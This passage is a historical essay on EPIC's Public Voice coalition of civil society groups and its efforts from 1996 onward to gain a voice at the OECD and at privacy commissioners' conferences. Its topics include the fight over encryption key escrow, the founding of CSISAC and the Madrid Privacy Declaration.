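# The Public Voice: a history of EPIC's civil society coalition since 1996

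## What The Public Voice is and how it began in Paris in 1996

The Public Voice is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and a series of conferences, meant to bring civil society into international meetings on Internet policy. Civil society means groups that speak for citizens or consumers, not governments or business. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, convenes the coalition. On its mission page, The Public Voice gives 1996 as its founding year and lists events in eighteen places, including Buenos Aires, Cape Town, Seoul and Wroclaw. Subjects have included privacy, freedom of expression, consumer protection and Internet governance. The NGOs usually meet in the same city as the officials, often just before the official meeting, and present their views to the officials.

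Marc Rotenberg led EPIC from its founding in 1994 until April 2020 and was involved in most of this history. He had taught information privacy law at Georgetown University since 1991, and had testified to Congress on computer crime before EPIC existed.

Much of the story takes place at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body set up in 1961. Its policy guidelines are not binding, but member governments often borrow from them. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, the Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC) and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) have had a formal role in the OECD's work since 1962, and civil society groups later spent more than a decade seeking equal status. The other main setting is the commissioners' conference, the annual meeting of the world's data protection authorities.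 It was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC) until late 2019, when it became the Global Privacy Assembly.

### The quarrel over encryption keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the early 1990s it was spreading from military and intelligence use into ordinary software, and police and spy agencies feared that their wiretaps would stop working. In response, the US government proposed key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key and gives it to officials who have legal authority to request it.

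The first version was the Clipper chip, a device for secure telephones. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996) explains how it worked. The manufacturer burnt a unique key into each chip, and two government agencies each held half of that key. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key and exchanged a block of data containing the chip's serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the chip's own key. An investigator with a warrant could read the serial number, ask both agencies for their halves, join them and decrypt the call. The investigator could then decrypt every later call on that telephone as well.

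Although hardly anyone bought a Clipper telephone, the government could still influence encryption through export controls. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but companies could rarely get a licence to export products with keys longer than 40 bits, and 40-bit keys were already weak. In May 1996, as EPIC (1996) reported in its newsletter, an administration working group proposed loosening those controls for products whose keys were held in escrow, either in the United States or in a country that had agreed to share keys with it.

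A plan like that depends on other governments. In July 1996 the administration was "pressing for a global system for unlocking encrypted messages when necessary", according to a government release that circulated online under the heading *New Clinton (anti-) Encryption Policy* (1996). The OECD was the obvious place to seek other governments' support. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, called its first meeting of cryptography experts "the brainchild of U.S. policymakers" (IEEE, *Summary report on the OECD ad hoc meeting of experts on cryptography*, 1996). OECD support would also have helped at home. The free-market Cato Institute's *US Governments Encryption Policy Dodge* pointed out that Congress would find key escrow easier to accept once other governments had accepted it. Critics called the tactic "policy laundering", a term that lambda (1996), a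 French Internet newsletter, attributed to unnamed sources.

Privacy and human rights groups had two main reasons to care. Dissidents and human rights workers were already using encryption against governments that persecuted them, and a worldwide escrow system would have given those governments a model to copy. The groups also doubted that "voluntary" escrow would stay voluntary. In *Prepared Statement of Marc Rotenberg*, Rotenberg (1997) quoted to Congress from FBI documents that EPIC had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. In a February 1993 briefing paper, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Justice Department had concluded that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product contained them, and that this required legislation.

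In early 1996 the OECD gave an expert group, chaired by Norman Reaburn of the Australian Attorney-General's Department, one year to draft guidelines on cryptography policy. Business had access from the start. Representatives of the Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC) took part when the group met in Washington on 8 May, and the day before, the OECD had co-sponsored a forum with BIAC and the International Chamber of Commerce. The OECD (1996) news release that reports both events mentions no NGO. The two business bodies had also written their own draft, which the group discussed at length, according to *Cryptography changes everything* (Greenleaf, 1996).

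EPIC did have some access to the OECD's work, however. An OECD spokeswoman told lambda in July 1996 that the organisation had invited EPIC's experts to preliminary meetings. Rotenberg told Congress that he had served as the panel's privacy expert, attended its meetings in Washington, Paris and Canberra, and taken part in the drafting. But civil society had no standing committee like BIAC, and its access was limited to one invited expert and whatever he could arrange.

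### The conference of 25 September 1996

Among other things, he arranged a conference in Paris. Thorel (1996) announced it in *Cryptologie* a week beforehand as "The Public Voice and the Development of International Encryption Policy" and named five sponsors: EPIC, the Global Internet Liberty Campaign (GILC), the Internet Privacy Coalition, the Open Society Institute and *Planète Internet*, a French magazine. It was set for 25 September, the day before the OECD's experts were to begin a two-day meeting in the same city. Business had likewise held a forum in Washington in May, the day before the drafting session there.

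The fullest account is in the 2 October newsletter of EPIC (1996), an organiser. Michael Kirby, a judge of the High Court of Australia, gave the opening speech. He was a shrewd choice because he had chaired the OECD expert groups behind its earlier guidelines on privacy and on information security, so the delegates could hardly treat him as an outsider. Kirby drew ten principles for sound policy from his human rights work on HIV/AIDS. He warned that governments generally listen to security and police agencies, and said there should be "voices of equal strength" to speak for human rights and privacy. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Cryptography* reproduces this passage.

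Many officials took part. Reaburn and John Dryden, who headed the OECD's work on information policy, welcomed the participants, and delegates from Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan moderated the four panels. The first panel included the cryptographers Ross Anderson of Cambridge, Matt Blaze of AT&T and Whitfield Diffie, the co-inventor of public-key encryption. The human rights panel included representatives of EPIC, Privacy International, the American Civil Liberties Union and the French Human Rights League, as well as a member of the French data protection authority. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, spoke on what users needed. The last panel, on law, included Joel Reidenberg, a law professor, and Kevin O'Connor, the Australian privacy commissioner.

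On the same day a group of NGOs released a resolution. GILC had organised it. This was a new alliance of civil liberties groups, formed at the Internet Society's annual meeting in Montreal that summer, and one aim in the Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Statement of Principles* was to let people encrypt their communications "without restriction". The text, EPIC's *Resolution in Support of the Freedom to Use Cryptography* (1996), made three requests of the OECD:

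- to base its cryptography policy on citizens' fundamental right to communicate in private;
- to resist policies that would encourage communication networks "designed for surveillance";
- to turn its attention to growing public concern about surveillance technologies.

The signatories mentioned key escrow only in the preamble, as "a direct threat to the privacy rights of citizens", and did not explicitly ask the OECD to reject it. Thirteen organisations had signed when EPIC posted the text. A week later its newsletter listed fifteen, with Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation added. The posting is timestamped 02:23 GMT on 25 September, before dawn in Paris, so the groups must have agreed on the resolution before the day's discussions and used the conference as the occasion to release it.

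### What the OECD adopted

The OECD's Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997) on 27 March of that year. Its guidelines contain eight principles, which partly resemble the resolution. Under the fifth, national policies should respect the fundamental rights of individuals to privacy, "including secrecy of communications". This is close to the resolution's first request. In the resolution, however, this right was to be the basis of the whole policy, while in the guidelines it is one of eight principles for governments to balance against one another. The second principle gives users a right to choose any cryptographic method, "subject to applicable law", which lets governments remove much of that right through legislation.

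The two texts differ on surveillance. The sixth principle allows national policies to provide for "lawful access" to decrypted messages or keys. Under this principle, governments considering such access should weigh the benefits against the risk of misuse, the cost and the chance of technical failure, and the process should leave a record that others can audit. The OECD added that the principle does not imply that governments "should, or should not, initiate legislation" of this kind. It also suggested that key management systems could help balance the interests of users and police, an idea close to the reasoning behind escrow. The guidelines do not address the request about surveillance technologies in general.

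Judging by the text it adopted, the OECD declined to endorse key escrow rather than rejecting it. EPIC, however, announced a rejection, and Rotenberg told Congress that the American delegate had asked member countries outright whether they wished to endorse the concept, and that only one, which already had an escrow law, supported him. In February 1997, Reuters' *Global group fails to endorse Clinton encryption plan* (1997) described a draft that took neither side. A US Commerce Department official praised the draft as a helpful step, while Netscape's policy counsel complained that it did not help. In March, Markoff (1997), in *U.S. Rebuffed in Global Proposal For Eavesdropping on the Internet*, called the outcome a setback for the Clinton administration, but also quoted a European Commission analyst who said that anybody could interpret parts of the guidelines in their own way. Baker, who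 had been on the American delegation, conceded that it had done more to raise awareness than to win language amounting to an endorsement.

The United States failed mostly because governments disagreed, and their disagreements were visible well before the Paris conference. In May 1996 EPIC wrote that an agreement based on key escrow seemed unlikely, citing Japan's constitutional ban on wiretapping as one obstacle. According to lambda, the United States, France and Britain were on one side at the June meeting and Japan and the Scandinavian countries were on the other, with Germany undecided. Markoff found much the same division nine months later, except that Japan was by then said to be moving towards the American position. (He counted both Britain and France as backers of the proposal, while Rotenberg counted one country. They may have been describing different times.) Software companies also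 disliked escrow, and business had an established channel to the drafters through BIAC.

No known document from those months connects any government's position with the conference or the resolution. The conference may have strengthened the resolve of delegates who already had doubts. Its moderators came from four countries outside the pro-escrow camp, so its audience may already have partly agreed with it. If EPIC did affect the wording, it more likely did so through Rotenberg's place in the drafting sessions, and the main evidence for what he did there is his own testimony. The OECD (1997) attributed the breadth of the guidelines to "the diversity of views among Member countries".

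Within weeks of the guidelines, lambda's *Big Brother goes international* (1997) reported new escrow plans in the United States, France and Britain. EPIC could now cite the guidelines against such plans. At a conference in Brussels that September, it joined Privacy International in accusing the United States of breaking an international agreement, in a press release circulated by Banisar, *EPIC and PI Charge US Violates Intl Crypto Agreement* (1997). The charge was legally weak, since the guidelines are not binding and say themselves that they yield to national law. It made more sense politically, because the United States had endorsed a text that relied on markets and user choice and was now drafting controls.

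### Whether a coalition existed in 1996

According to the mission page, EPIC established "the Public Voice coalition" in 1996, but documents from that year support a narrower claim. The September announcement uses "the public voice" as part of an event's title, and none of the five sponsors it lists has that name. EPIC's newsletter mentions a "new coalition" in connection with Paris, but that coalition is GILC. EPIC (2000) listed GILC, the Internet Free Expression Alliance and the Internet Privacy Coalition as the alliances it belonged to, but not The Public Voice.

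The phrase seems to have become a name through repetition, as EPIC used it in the title of one conference after another, beginning with Ottawa in 1998. The earliest known text that treats it as the name of a standing body dates from January 2003, when Rotenberg told an OECD meeting in Honolulu that "The Public Voice was established to bring the voice of the noncommercial community" into Internet policy (*The Public Voice Priorities*, 2003). The earliest known contemporaneous use of the word "coalition" is from 2008, when CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, described itself in *Civil Society issues Declaration on OECD Role in Internet Policy* as working with other members of "The Public Voice" coalition. Earlier examples may well turn up in newsletters and conference papers from the years between.

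Later accounts apply the name to earlier events, but differ on which ones. The Public Voice's *International Civil Society Coalition To Discuss Global Privacy Standards* includes a list of past events that credits the 1996 conference to EPIC and *Planète Internet*, and everything from 1998 onwards to "the Public Voice coalition". Another page on the same site, *OECD Technology Foresight Forum*, credits the 1998 event to "EPIC and a coalition of NGOs". EPIC (2016) used the word "campaign" instead. The first conference was in 1996, and the coalition seems to have formed around the series afterwards.

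### Money and organisation

The mission page is the only known source on the project's finances, and it gives no amounts. The initial support came from the Ford Foundation and George Soros's Open Society Institute, which had also been one of the sponsors in Paris. Part of the money paid for travel, which was important because a small NGO can rarely afford to send someone to Dubai or Honolulu for an OECD meeting. The Public Voice also supported other organisations directly, and it names six of them, including Privacy International, European Digital Rights (EDRi), Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and that group's Peruvian counterpart. EPIC later took over the funding through the EPIC Public Voice Fund. Some of the groups that appeared beside EPIC at these meetings had therefore received support through its project, which matters when counting them as independent voices.

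The mission page has a heading "Coalition", but the ten entries under it are hardly a membership list. Most are newsletters and news sites, and one is an information service run by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency. The Canadian clinic plainly considered itself a member in 2008, so membership meant something to those involved, though probably no more than taking part in an event or signing a statement. There is no sign of admission rules or dues.

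The Public Voice was in practice a programme that EPIC's staff ran, with partners who changed from one conference to the next. There is no trace of a board, a charter or a legal form separate from EPIC's. EPIC was itself a project of the Fund for Constitutional Government in those years, and in 1996 its supporters made out their cheques to the Fund, a civil liberties non-profit founded in 1974.

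## How the coalition sought a permanent place for civil society at the OECD

After 1996, EPIC and its partners kept using the format of the Paris conference. By 2008 it had become a routine:

1. Hold a civil society meeting in the same city as an OECD meeting, usually the day before.
2. Invite the officials in charge of the OECD meeting.
3. Agree on a joint statement.
4. Present it in the official session.
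5. Ask for a permanent advisory committee, like the ones that business and trade unions have in BIAC and TUAC.

Of the coalition's requests, the one for a committee mattered most, because the OECD does most of its policy work in committees between conferences. A good conference gave the NGOs a hearing for only a few days. In December 2008, they eventually obtained the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), attached to the OECD committee that deals with Internet policy.

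### Ottawa, October 1998

The OECD's ministerial conference on electronic commerce ran from 7 to 9 October 1998 and drew almost 1,000 people. The Public Voice conference took place on the first day, before the main sessions began. GILC sponsored it in cooperation with EPIC, the Open Society Institute and three Canadian groups, and GILC (1998) counted more than 140 participants. John Manley, the Canadian industry minister and chair of the ministerial conference, gave the opening speech. He told the NGOs that the ministers had heard their concerns, according to *The Public Voice in the Development of Internet Policy* (Akdeniz, 1999), a report by one of the speakers. Louise Sylvan of Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, said that the first draft of the OECD's consumer guidelines had been fine but that the second was "gutted".

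The NGOs also had a place on the official programme. In its proceedings, the OECD (1999) called the conference its first ministerial event to bring consumer, labour and social interests together with governments and industry. Sylvan spoke in the closing session. On the afternoon of 8 October, labour and NGO leaders held a session coordinated by TUAC, and Rotenberg was one of the last speakers. At the same time, the ministers were holding a meeting open only to national delegations, where they were due to act on the conference documents. Business leaders were also excluded from that meeting, but they had already submitted a full action plan, which the conference treated as one of its three key documents.

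The NGOs complained about this difference in a letter they wrote during the conference, *Letter to Ministers Attending OECD Ministerial Conference on Electronic Commerce, Ottawa* (1998), which was posted by the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), a Canadian group. The signatories, sixteen organisations and five individuals, regretted that the OECD had given them no chance to submit a comparable document beforehand. They asked for a Public Interest Advisory Committee with members from human rights, privacy, consumer protection and access. They also wanted governments to lift all controls on encryption and to find ways to enforce the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, since industry self-regulation had "failed to provide adequate assurance". Finally, they asked to join a new advisory group on tax for governments and business, which a US official had mentioned.

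The OECD accepted the letter as a conference document and summarised its main requests in the official report, but did not act on the most important one, a public interest committee. Its seven-point programme of future work included no such committee, and it planned its technical groups on taxation "with business". When the OECD printed the letter in the proceedings, it titled it a "TUAC letter" and left out the signatures. This was probably only a filing decision, but it illustrates the NGOs' problem. The OECD had no category for them, so it put their letter under the trade unions.

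### Paris, Dubai and Honolulu

The OECD's Secretary-General had promised in Ottawa to convene a follow-up meeting in about a year, and the OECD held a Forum on Electronic Commerce in Paris on 12 and 13 October 1999. The Public Voice met there the day before. According to GILC's *Previous Events*, EPIC organised the meeting with IRIS, a French Internet rights group, while TUAC hosted it and the Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue helped. The draft programme for the OECD's *Business-Government Symposium* (1999) also places an alliance of business associations at the OECD on 11 October.

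The NGOs' requests in Paris are known only from individual speeches. In *What's Next?* (Lawson 1999), the Canadian lawyer Philippa Lawson argued that the public interest lay in spreading the benefits of electronic commerce, such as Internet access, and limiting its drawbacks, such as lost privacy and the difficulty of getting redress from a distant seller. She did not think it lay in promoting electronic commerce over other kinds.

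The Public Voice lists an event in Dubai on 15 January 2001, "The Public Voice in Emerging Market Economies", held alongside an OECD conference on electronic commerce, but names no partners or demands.

The Honolulu meeting of 14 January 2003 came closest to an official event, because the coalition organised it jointly with the OECD's committee for information, computer and communications policy (ICCP). The OECD's forum on the digital economy followed over the next two days, and Rotenberg reported to it from the floor. His report mostly listed requests by individual speakers. Anna Fielder of Consumers International wanted the OECD to extend its consumer guidelines to websites that give financial or medical advice, where a mistake can do far more harm than an undelivered CD. Joichi Ito, an expert on Japanese Internet policy, wanted the privacy guidelines applied to government databases. Others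 called for laws against spam, more technical experts in policymaking and workers' right to use their employers' networks without surveillance. Rotenberg argued for civil society participation "on an ongoing basis", but his report did not repeat the request for an advisory committee.

He ended by mentioning the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in two stages, in 2003 and 2005. Few records describe the coalition's part in the summit, and they don't suggest that the coalition led civil society's work at the UN. The Public Voice invited its supporters to join the summit's civil society caucus on Internet governance. It later publicised meetings of the Internet Governance Forum, the annual UN discussion that came out of the summit. In 2008 the coalition and its partners urged OECD governments to support the forum.

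### Seoul, June 2008

The OECD set its next ministerial on the subject for 17 and 18 June 2008 in Seoul, under the title "The Future of the Internet Economy". This time the NGOs started early, and The Public Voice scheduled regular conference calls from February 2007. It also announced on its website an OECD forum on the participative web, to be held in Ottawa that October. Before the ministerial, at least one government treated the coalition as the normal channel for participation. Industry Canada, the ministry that had hosted the 1998 conference, told Canadians that they could take part through Public Voice.

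The civil society forum took place on 16 June, with more than 150 participants from 15 countries. The Public Voice and TUAC organised it with a reference group of seven organisations, including EPIC, Consumers Korea, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and the international Association for Progressive Communications (APC). Ermert (2008) reported in *OECD talks convergence creativity confidence answers welcome* that business and the technical community held their own forums before the ministerial. The NGOs and unions had also prepared a long background paper, which resolved their 1998 complaint that they could not submit anything in advance.

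Their joint statement, the Seoul Declaration, appears in full in CSISAC's *Reference Documents* (2016). Several of its demands concerned papers that the OECD had already written. The signatories wanted the existing guidance on online identity theft, mobile commerce and RFID (radio tags that can identify objects at a distance) turned into formal recommendations of the OECD's Council. That was a realistic thing to ask, and only people who followed the OECD closely would have thought of it. Other demands were much harder for governments to accept:

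- to oppose mandatory filtering and censorship of Internet content;
- to set international data protection standards that are legally enforceable;
- to stop network providers from discriminating against particular applications or content;
- to reject longer copyright terms, and any plan to cut people off from the Internet over alleged infringement;
- to promote core labour standards.

In the last part, the signatories reminded ministers that they had asked for an advisory body in 1998, ten years earlier, and urged the OECD "to establish now the Civil Society Advisory Committee".

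Supporters had drafted the declaration on an open mailing list but finished it only on the day of the forum. In *By end June 17th* (2008), Karen Banks of APC apologised for giving organisations until the end of the next day to endorse it. More signed later, bringing the total to 86 organisations and at least 99 individuals by January 2009, according to CSISAC's news archive (2021).

In his closing remarks on 18 June, the OECD's Secretary-General, Ángel Gurría, supported giving civil society a formal role. The NGOs wrote a charter, discussed it publicly and submitted it on 7 November. EFF recounts that the ICCP committee accepted the proposal in December, along with a similar one from the technical community. The NGOs had asked for an advisory committee to the whole OECD, but the council they got was attached to one of its committees.

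EPIC's campaign was one of several reasons the OECD agreed in 2008 to give civil society a permanent place, which it had not done in 1998. The coalition's persistence and preparation surely helped. But in the meantime the UN summit had made it normal for civil society to take part in Internet policy alongside governments and business. The OECD was also opening this committee to outsiders generally, and the technical community gained its place at the same meeting.

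### What CSISAC may do

CSISAC acts through a steering committee, normally of six to eight people, and a liaison who handles contact with the OECD. According to CSISAC's description of its structure, steering committee members are allowed to read and comment on every draft that the OECD makes available to its own committee members. They may also suggest speakers and press for subjects in the two-year work programme. The liaison and one other member normally attend the OECD committee's meetings. CSISAC also takes part in the working parties below that committee, where specialists discuss subjects such as privacy and security in more detail.

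CSISAC has no vote and cannot block OECD recommendations, which member governments approve by consensus. It also may not publish the drafts it sees, because the OECD's disclosure rules apply to it. In 2010, it commented on a detailed OECD paper about Internet intermediaries (companies such as access providers and search engines) that the public could not yet read. Ordinary CSISAC members therefore depend on the steering committee to tell them what is happening, within the limits of those rules.

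CSISAC is open to anyone from civil society who endorses the Seoul Declaration, shows a commitment to the public interest and does not represent a business, a technical organisation or a public authority. By 2017 it claimed more than 200 organisations, activists and scholars as members.

### Cancún and the digitalisation project

By the next ministerial, held in Cancún from 21 to 23 June 2016, civil society's participation had become official. CSISAC, BIAC, TUAC and the technical community's committee each organised a forum on the first day as recognised advisers. CSISAC had also submitted proposals on two drafts of the ministers' declaration and warned that it expected to support the result only if the OECD supported the goals of the Seoul Declaration.

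At its forum, Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School spoke on "surveillance capitalism", her term for an economy built on collecting data about people's behaviour. The NGOs reaffirmed the Seoul Declaration and added newer concerns, including market concentration and the transparency of algorithms.

According to CSISAC's charter, the OECD also endorsed at Cancún extending CSISAC's mandate to the entire organisation, with the same standing as BIAC and TUAC. This account of what changed is doubtful because the charter places the endorsement at the civil society forum, rather than in a decision by the OECD's Council, and still uses the words "it is anticipated" about equal standing.

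In April 2017 the OECD invited Rotenberg to represent CSISAC in the steering group of its "horizontal" project on digitalisation, which linked more than 70 projects in 14 committees. Until the digitalisation project ended, civil society had a representative in work well beyond the committee that had admitted it.

### Who ran CSISAC

At first EPIC did much of the work. Its employee Katitza Rodriguez was the first liaison and ran the first election, in 2009, asking for nominations through The Public Voice's mailing list. EPIC did not stand because it was running the vote. The new steering committee then added Rotenberg as a ninth member for a single term, in recognition of EPIC's efforts since Ottawa.

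Others soon shared the work. The first committee included people from APC, Consumers Korea and Privacy International, and by 2010 Stephanie Perrin was the liaison. When Meryem Marzouki of EDRi stepped down in 2015, CSISAC published a notice calling her its "architect" and naming the Open Society Foundations, EPIC and EDRi as its main supporters.

CSISAC has a charter, a membership list and elections, which made it separate from The Public Voice in ways that The Public Voice was never separate from EPIC. But CSISAC and The Public Voice stayed closely linked through people and money. Rotenberg tied for first place in CSISAC's 2015 election, when five candidates ran for five elected seats, and came first in 2017. In 2016 CSISAC still described itself as "an outgrowth of the Public Voice campaign".

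### Access and influence

The NGOs clearly gained access to the OECD. In 1998 they could not submit a paper before the conference, but ten years later they had a right to read the drafts. It is much harder to establish whether this access changed what the OECD wrote.

CSISAC's most specific claim is that its volunteers helped to win explicit references to transparency, human rights and responsibility in the OECD's security guidelines, revised in 2015, and to replace an approach based on national security with one based on managing risk. As evidence, it pointed out that the OECD had agreed to launch the guidelines at an event hosted by EPIC. This is good evidence of a friendly relationship, but weak evidence that CSISAC's volunteers changed the text. Rotenberg had made a similar claim in Honolulu about the cryptography and security guidelines, also without identifying a passage. Testing such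 claims properly would require comparing successive drafts with CSISAC's comments on them, which is difficult for outsiders because people given access to the drafts must keep them confidential.

In June 2011, CSISAC refused to support an OECD communiqué on Internet policymaking, which it said could undermine freedom of expression and privacy. The OECD issued it anyway, which is the clearest evidence of a limit to CSISAC's influence. By 2017, CSISAC was recommending the OECD Council's principles for Internet policymaking to the G20 governments. CSISAC did not explain in its paper whether the later text had improved enough or the groups had become less demanding.

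The refusal is evidence against the charge that such consultation is token, meaning that it lends legitimacy to decisions already made, because a purely decorative body would be unlikely to embarrass its host. EDRi, EFF and several other groups also publicly criticised the text or backed the decision. In its own defence of the process, a statement to a later ministerial, CSISAC (2022) said that it received documents in advance, could comment on them and could give feedback at meetings. These are real rights, but CSISAC was thanking its host at the time, and a committee can still consider a comment and not act on it.

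Independent research on this question is scarce. The most relevant comparison is Bozzini and Pascual Dapena's *Towards meaningful civil society participation at the international level*. It is an OECD working paper that draws on a project funded by the European Commission, so it is hardly a neutral source on the OECD. It covers 26 arrangements through which international bodies consult outsiders. CSISAC is not one of them, but the paper's criteria are still useful. Bozzini and Pascual Dapena distinguish consultation, in which outsiders give their views on a question officials have defined, from engagement, in which outsiders work with officials at every stage and have the resources to do so. They also found that participation lasts longer when it has a formal structure, support staff and steady funding.

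CSISAC is well structured, and its right to press for topics in the work programme gives it somewhat more than a consultative role. But it is poorly resourced and has relied on volunteers and a few donors. As early as 1998, at the Ottawa conference, Harry Hochheiser of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility said that lack of money kept NGOs from promoting their views.

Lack of money also affects who takes part. Apart from Consumers International, a worldwide federation, every organisation that signed the Ottawa letter came from North America, Europe or Australia. CSISAC's rules allow the elected members to appoint others for balance, but this added little balance at first. In 2009 they appointed Rashmi Rangnath of Public Knowledge, an American group, explaining that she was from India and could bring the perspective of developing countries. The 2017 committee was more varied. Voters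 elected Valeria Milanes of the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles in Argentina, among others, and the elected members appointed two people to represent Asia.

OECD policies also reach countries outside the organisation. In Honolulu in 2003, Anne Carblanc, presenting the OECD's work on consumer trust, recommended extending the consensus behind its policies to non-member countries. This weakens the argument that, because the OECD is a club of mostly rich countries, NGOs from those countries are the right ones to hold it to account.

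## Conferences and declarations at the privacy commissioners' annual meetings

The commissioners' conference was devoted entirely to privacy, which at the OECD competed with trade, tax and economic growth. The commissioners enforced privacy law in their own countries and met every year, while the OECD held its Internet ministerials eight to ten years apart. A small NGO could reach regulators from dozens of countries in one trip.

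The commissioners' annual conference had two parts. Only accredited authorities and observers could attend the closed session, where the commissioners adopted resolutions. The open session also admitted companies, academics, journalists and NGOs, and drew more than 700 people to Tirana in 2019, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Convergence and Connectivity* (2020). NGOs had no assured role in either part. A different authority hosted the conference each year and had wide freedom in arranging it, so NGOs had to renegotiate their place each time.

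At the closing plenary in Venice in 2000, Rotenberg asked for privacy and consumer protection to have parity with trade and law enforcement and called the role of NGOs vital, as Waters reported in *Keeping our heads above water* (2000). He made much the same case at the closing session in Brussels in 2018. EPIC's *Rotenberg Addresses Role of Civil Society, Ethics at Commissioner's Conference* (2018) quotes him as saying, "This cannot be a conversation between governments and industry."

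### The conferences from 2004 to 2018

The coalition responded by holding its own meeting just before the official one, as it already did at the OECD. A dash in the table means no attendance figure is known.

| Date | City | Theme | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2004 | Wrocław | Privacy in a New Era | – |
| 25 September 2007 | Montreal | Privacy Rights in a World Under Surveillance | – |
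| 3 November 2009 | Madrid | Global Privacy Standards for a Global World | almost 200 |
| 25 October 2010 | Jerusalem | Next Generation Privacy Challenges and Opportunities | civil society from 20 countries |
| 31 October 2011 | Mexico City | Privacy is Freedom | more than 200, from 25 countries |
| 22 October 2012 | Punta del Este | Privacy Rights are a Global Challenge | – |
| 24 September 2013 | Warsaw | Our Data, Our Lives | – |
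| 25 September 2017 | Hong Kong | Emerging Privacy Issues | – |
| 23 October 2018 | Brussels | AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights | – |

One sidebar on The Public Voice's website dates the Warsaw conference to 2012, but EPIC's *NGOs, Experts, Officials Gather in Warsaw for Public Voice Conference* (2013) confirms that it took place in 2013. The home page gave the date of the Punta del Este meeting as 22 October 2011, a year too early. The site's main list of events omits the Mexico City conference, which EPIC's *Advocates, Academics, and Privacy Officials Gather in Mexico City* describes as well attended.

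EPIC's staff did much of the organising. According to EDRi's *DPA conference backed by civil society meeting* (2004), EDRi hosted the Wrocław meeting with EPIC and Privacy International, and Cédric Laurant, a policy counsel at EPIC, was the contact. Lillie Coney, EPIC's associate director, chaired the Jerusalem conference and an organising committee of about twenty people. Eleni Kyriakides of EPIC moderated in Hong Kong. But the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a Canadian coalition, organised the Montreal workshop, and EPIC was one of seven collaborating groups.

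Regulators often helped to pay for these events. Canada's privacy commissioner sponsored the Montreal workshop, the Israeli authority was among the sponsors in Jerusalem, and Mexico's regulator co-sponsored the 2011 conference with EPIC. This was awkward for groups whose job included criticising regulators, but it did not stop them from doing so in Montreal. Thirteen organisations, including EPIC, signed a *Declaration of Civil Society Organizations* (2007) there, complaining that too many privacy commissions had become "mere administrative agencies" or had let security agencies intimidate them. The signatories wanted commissioners to take their case to the public, the media and, if necessary, the courts.

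Three days later, Jennifer Stoddart, the Canadian commissioner who had sponsored the workshop, tabled this declaration in the commissioners' closed session, which the NGOs could not attend. She did so "for information", according to the minutes, Global Privacy Assembly's *Closed Session Overview* (2007). The minutes record no discussion of it before the next item, the country reports, and no decision came of it.

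Meryem Marzouki, who took part in the workshop, warned in EDRi's *ENDitorial* (2007) that civil society groups risked meeting every year only to agree that things had got worse. She wanted them to bring in people from outside the mostly north-western, English-speaking circle of privacy advocates. She pointed out that in some countries privacy had to compete with the fight against corruption and illiteracy, and the usual arguments about security were of little use.

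### "More than a dozen" conferences, and the 2015 dispute

In April 2015 The Public Voice stated that it had organised, with NGO partners, "more than a dozen conferences" at the commissioners' annual meetings. Its main list of events supports only six by that date, or seven with Mexico City. A longer list on its page for the Jerusalem conference adds Hong Kong in 1999 and Venice in 2000, bringing the total to nine.

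The Hong Kong and Venice meetings plausibly belong on the list of the coalition's events. EPIC and Privacy International planned the Hong Kong meeting for the day of the commissioners' closed session, according to Greenleaf (1999). Participants from a dozen countries and territories issued a declaration there, as Estivill-Castro, Brankovic and Dowe reported in *Privacy advocates meet in Hong Kong* (1999). The official programme in Venice began with a day called "The Public Voice in Privacy Policy", according to a copy that a mailing-list user, scerir, posted as *Privacy, International Conference* (2000).

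A generous count could include three more NGO events, for a total of exactly twelve. EPIC and Privacy International held surveillance conferences in The Hague in September 1994 and in Ottawa in September 1996, but the programmes, in Banisar's *Privacy International Conference* (1994) and *AST Final Agenda* (1996), do not mention the commissioners' annual meeting. NGOs also met before the commissioners' 2005 conference in Montreux, apparently without using the coalition's name. The coalition may have held other events that it never listed, but on the known evidence its figure was too high.

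The claim appeared in a complaint about the conference that the Dutch authority was to host in Amsterdam that October. The Public Voice had told the organisers it was concerned that NGOs had no formal part in the programme. NGOs also objected to the meeting's focus on trade between the European Union and the United States. It is not clear how the Dutch authority replied or whether it changed the programme. The Public Voice lists no event of its own in Amsterdam, or at any commissioners' meeting between Warsaw in 2013 and Hong Kong in 2017. This is consistent with the complaint, but the list is incomplete because it omits Mexico City, so it is poor evidence that no events took place.

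NGOs had a visible place again by 2017, though sometimes a small one. The Hong Kong event lasted ninety minutes, while the Wrocław and Montreal meetings had filled a day. Its speakers included John Edwards, the New Zealand commissioner who then chaired the conference, and Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, who chaired the European Union's group of regulators. In Brussels the next year, Rotenberg sat on an official panel with commissioners from several continents, according to the ICDPPC (2018) programme. In Tirana, the commissioners agreed to create a reference panel as a contact group with outside stakeholders. This was a step towards a formal channel, although "stakeholders" covers many groups besides NGOs.

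### The Madrid Privacy Declaration, 2009

Katitza Rodriguez of EPIC began collecting signatures twelve days before the Madrid conference. In her *Call for Signatures* (2009) she explained that the organising committee had prepared the text, and she asked for endorsements, not comments. The Public Voice's *The Madrid Privacy Declaration* has ten points. In the first three, the signatories reaffirm their support for established ideas: fair information practices (the basic duties of anyone who holds personal data), independent data protection authorities, and technology that collects as little personal data as possible. The remaining points contain the demands:

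- Countries should ratify Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, and those without a privacy law and an independent authority should establish them.
- Countries with privacy laws should enforce them, and people should hear promptly when someone discloses or misuses their data.
- Researchers should test whether removing names and other identifiers from data really keeps people anonymous.
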